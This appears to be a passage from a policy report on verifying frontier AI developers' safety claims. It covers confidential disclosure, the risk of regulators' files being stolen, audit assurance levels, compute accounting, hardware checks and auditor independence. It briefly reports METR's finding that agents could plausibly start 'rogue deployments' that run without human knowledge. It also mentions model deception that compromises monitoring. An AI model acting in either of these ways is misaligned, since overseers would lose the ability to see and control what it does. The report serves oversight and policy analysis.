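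OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures don't prove that a duty to publish the same figures would be harmless. Both companies chose when to publish, and both were trying to influence a debate about limits on AI. A fixed schedule might force a company to reveal a breakthrough weeks before a launch. Old figures also reveal less than new ones, and many of the published losses were for models that competitors had long since overtaken. A law could allow for this by delaying publication for six or twelve months.

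But a delay in telling a regulator is much harder to justify. Once a company has published a figure for how capable its best unreleased model is, it can't plausibly claim that such figures are too sensitive to give officials in confidence.

### A regulator's files can be stolen

Companies have better reason to be wary of officials when they doubt that officials can keep a secret. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished earnings results. According to the commission, traders used the results to make at least $4.1 million. In 2020 hackers stole documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency and later put some of them online.

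In an even closer parallel, hackers broke into a system in January 2024 where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that anyone had copied the files, but it had to warn the plants that someone might have. An AI regulator that collected every developer's security plans would create a similar target, and one break-in could expose the weaknesses of all the leading companies.

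The damage from a theft of regulators' files would depend on what they had kept. A stolen compute figure might embarrass a company or help a rival a little, but a description of an unfixed security flaw could help someone steal the model's weights, which can't be recalled once taken. Regulators should therefore avoid holding weights and keep detailed security plans only for as long as they need them, as Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires.

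SB 53 reduces the risk in a different way. The developer keeps the unredacted originals, so California can't lose them. But state officials can't check whether a redaction was justified until they have a reason to ask for the original, and the developer may have redacted the information that would have given them one.

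## How can claims be checked without spreading secrets?

An outsider who reads both the full and redacted versions of a document can tell the public whether the missing passages matter without revealing them. Anthropic allowed this for a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Other ways of checking a developer's claims in confidence also depend on a go-between, but they differ in how much the go-between sees and how much it must take on trust.

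### Checking from outside

The least intrusive arrangement is for companies to file information confidentially and for officials to publish only combined figures. California will try this from January 2027, when Cal OES must give the legislature its first anonymised report on incidents. A filing records what a company was willing to put in writing, which is useful if lying carries a penalty, but officials have to trust that the contents are true.

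Combined figures also protect secrets poorly when there are few developers. Suppose a regulator publishes that AI agents do an average of 30% of the research at four developers. A developer whose own figure is 18% can work out that the other three average 34%. If there were only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure.

In testing through a restricted interface, the tester sends the model questions and reads its answers but never handles the weights. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only this kind of access at the end of 2025. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. The tester also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the company will use or sell.

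Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that querying a model from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with the weights can study the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see how the developer had trained and tested the model.

Later audits partly support them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about models automating research. Using internal material, METR found that Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Questioning the model would not have revealed these flaws. METR called the evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in an important field.

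### Working inside the company

Inspectors on a developer's premises can read sensitive files without taking copies away. They can compare the company's records with its public statements, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the written rules. But they have to trust that they have seen the files that matter, and their findings soon go out of date. METR and Redwood Research inspected OpenAI this way after the Hugging Face break-in, within limits that OpenAI set.

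Embedded evaluators stay longer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on September 18 and explained that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff.

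A team from METR had started work by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

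Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is preparing to do embedded work itself, but its point about timing is sound. An evaluator on site might have seen the June alert, but might not have interpreted it any better than OpenAI's staff did.

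Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two assessments based on deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The arrangement therefore at least allows public disagreement.

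Redactions make the other assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, harder for outsiders to use. Anthropic made them to avoid helping other developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which gives readers some idea of what is missing.

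METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

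### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest plan for private auditing. Auditors would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a favourable report on its main product could miss a riskier model that only its staff use.

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to rely on an audit:

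| Level | Access | What it could still miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Ready | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to models' internals; samples of training logs; compute records; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
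| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

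At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of its tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud. The cost is modest for the companies concerned, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that just meets California's $500 million revenue threshold.

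To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices it issues. The audit firm could divide the work so that few people see everything, and let only some of the team read the most sensitive files, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share at all. Tests should run in a secure environment that protects the developer's secrets and also stops the developer from watching the tests and training its next model to pass them.

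The auditors would give their full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and would publish a shorter version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Any approval would lapse when the facts behind it changed, such as when the company altered a safety filter.

An audit also needs something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Auditors could therefore certify that a company followed its procedure without anyone knowing whether the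 procedure works.

### Checking how much compute goes to research

Computing power is a more promising subject for an audit, because an auditor can count chips and hours. The limit on research compute in California's proposed SB 27 would depend on such a count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and datasets.
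2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the share that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, any discrepancies and an estimated error rate.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

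In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 19% for serving customers, and 4% each for safeguards and other research, while 7% sits idle. The last 2% goes to answering customers whose exchanges the company later uses in training, which brings the total for improving capabilities to 66%.

The conversion rate used in step two can change the result. Suppose a company runs its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 200,000 H100s. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the compute, but if each counts as 2.5, it takes 56%. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

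Sorting the jobs is harder. Dean and Larsen count work that helps both safety and capability as capability research, but concede they have no crisp definition. As a check, the company would publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, picked at random in proportion to their compute. A misclassified project that used 10% of all the compute in that class would appear in the sample about 96% of the time, but one that used 1% would appear only about 26% of the time.

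The auditor might see code, datasets and staff names, while the public would see only a few percentages and the project descriptions. Rivals would learn the company's priorities but little about its methods.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, though that figure is an estimate rather than a trial result.

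If 6% means a share of the company's total compute, the audit could easily show whether a company spends 66% or 20% of it on capability research, but not whether it spends 20% or 25%. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is about 20 million chip-hours every two weeks. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, almost three times the EU's threshold. An audit good enough to confirm a broad slowdown could therefore miss an entire training run that European law covers.

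Dean and Larsen also warn that executives might lie, staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and companies might shift work into better-looking categories without strictly lying. They would first put the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them somewhere with more serious penalties, such as a company's financial disclosures.

### Can hardware prove it?

In principle, chips could replace some of this trust. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms in April 2026, and the ones that were ready mostly relied on ordinary records and inspections:

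| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Physical inspection | Whether a data centre matches its description | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Usable now as a rough guide |
| Timing signals to a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Secure areas on AI chips | That an agreed program ran and gave a certain result | Needs research for regulatory use |
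| Proof of training | That a model came from the declared training process | Needs research |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval | That every party agreed before a training run began | Speculative |

A secure area on a chip could let a regulator confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold without seeing the model or its data. But the versions Ansari examined didn't work across many AI chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's version for ordinary processors. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried secure areas on H100 chips for tests that protect both sides, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

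In a proof of training, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data used between saves. A verifier then repeats a few of those stretches of training and checks that the results match the saved weights. This requires access to the weights and data, so one proposal is to protect them by running the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That adds up to five and a half to eight years, so metering would not be in wide use before late 2031. Because AAL-4 relies partly on hardware checks, late 2027 looks very optimistic for it.

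Even a perfect counter would reveal nothing about chips that the verifier doesn't know exist. Ansari suggests aiming, as nuclear inspectors do, for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, because no chip is likely to resist every attack by a government that owns it.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

Until such hardware exists, most checks will depend on people the developer has let in and may be paying. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A harsh report could cost Accenture its fee and damage its relations with an important supplier. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet.

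Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Auditors of frontier AI developers would find such a limit difficult to meet. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers would get 20% of its income from each if they paid equally, and it would need at least seven such clients to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, and wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to developers paying their auditors. ARI's plan for the government to choose one of two verifiers would also help.

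Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR could hire more people and move offices, but only a law or a binding contract could guarantee its access.

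It is difficult to restrict the movement of staff without losing expertise. Contributors to the report by Singer and colleagues have moved to developers and the state. Nobody has suggested that they did anything wrong, but a regulator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to anger it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions. They accept that a long wait might exclude too many experts, so they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow tasks on an audit but not lead it. Several of the people behind this proposal work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that stand to gain from more auditing.

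### Can evaluators warn the public?

Even an honest verifier is of little use if its contract stops it from reporting what it finds. In METR's pilot with four companies, any company could leave before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part, so one that disliked the findings could have kept itself out of the report. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with developers.

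The November assessments had better terms, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But if evaluators find a specific danger, no one can work out what to do about it from a general statement that some evidence is missing. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers certain employees of a developer and may not extend to outside evaluators. A law could give evaluators the right to send an unredacted warning to a regulator, regardless of their contract. This would carry little risk if the regulator already had to keep such information confidential.

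Each evaluator is also another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by code names. METR (2026) reported in an August security update that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its system exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

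### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American bank examiners publish little of the great deal they see. They keep their ratings of individual banks secret, and a bank generally may not reveal its own rating.

The comparison with bank supervision supports giving outsiders deep access in confidence, but bank examiners have legal authority that METR and Accenture lack. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to change its practices. Banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees, which suggests that industry funding is less of a problem than letting a company choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

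Bank examiners also have better measures. A bank's capital has an agreed definition, and the public can read audited accounts even though the examiners' reports are secret. AI has no equivalent, so if evaluators publish only their conclusions, outsiders have much less to check those conclusions against.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for banks than for AI developers, because news that a bank is weak can start a run that destroys it. Revealing that a model is dangerous doesn't usually make it more dangerous, unless the news points attackers to an unfixed flaw.

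Secrecy can also hide poor supervision. The public did not learn how slowly examiners had acted on Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses until the bank had collapsed and the Federal Reserve had published its review. An AI law could require regulators to publish their main findings on each developer after a year or two. By then the company should have fixed the flaws, and the models would be out of date.
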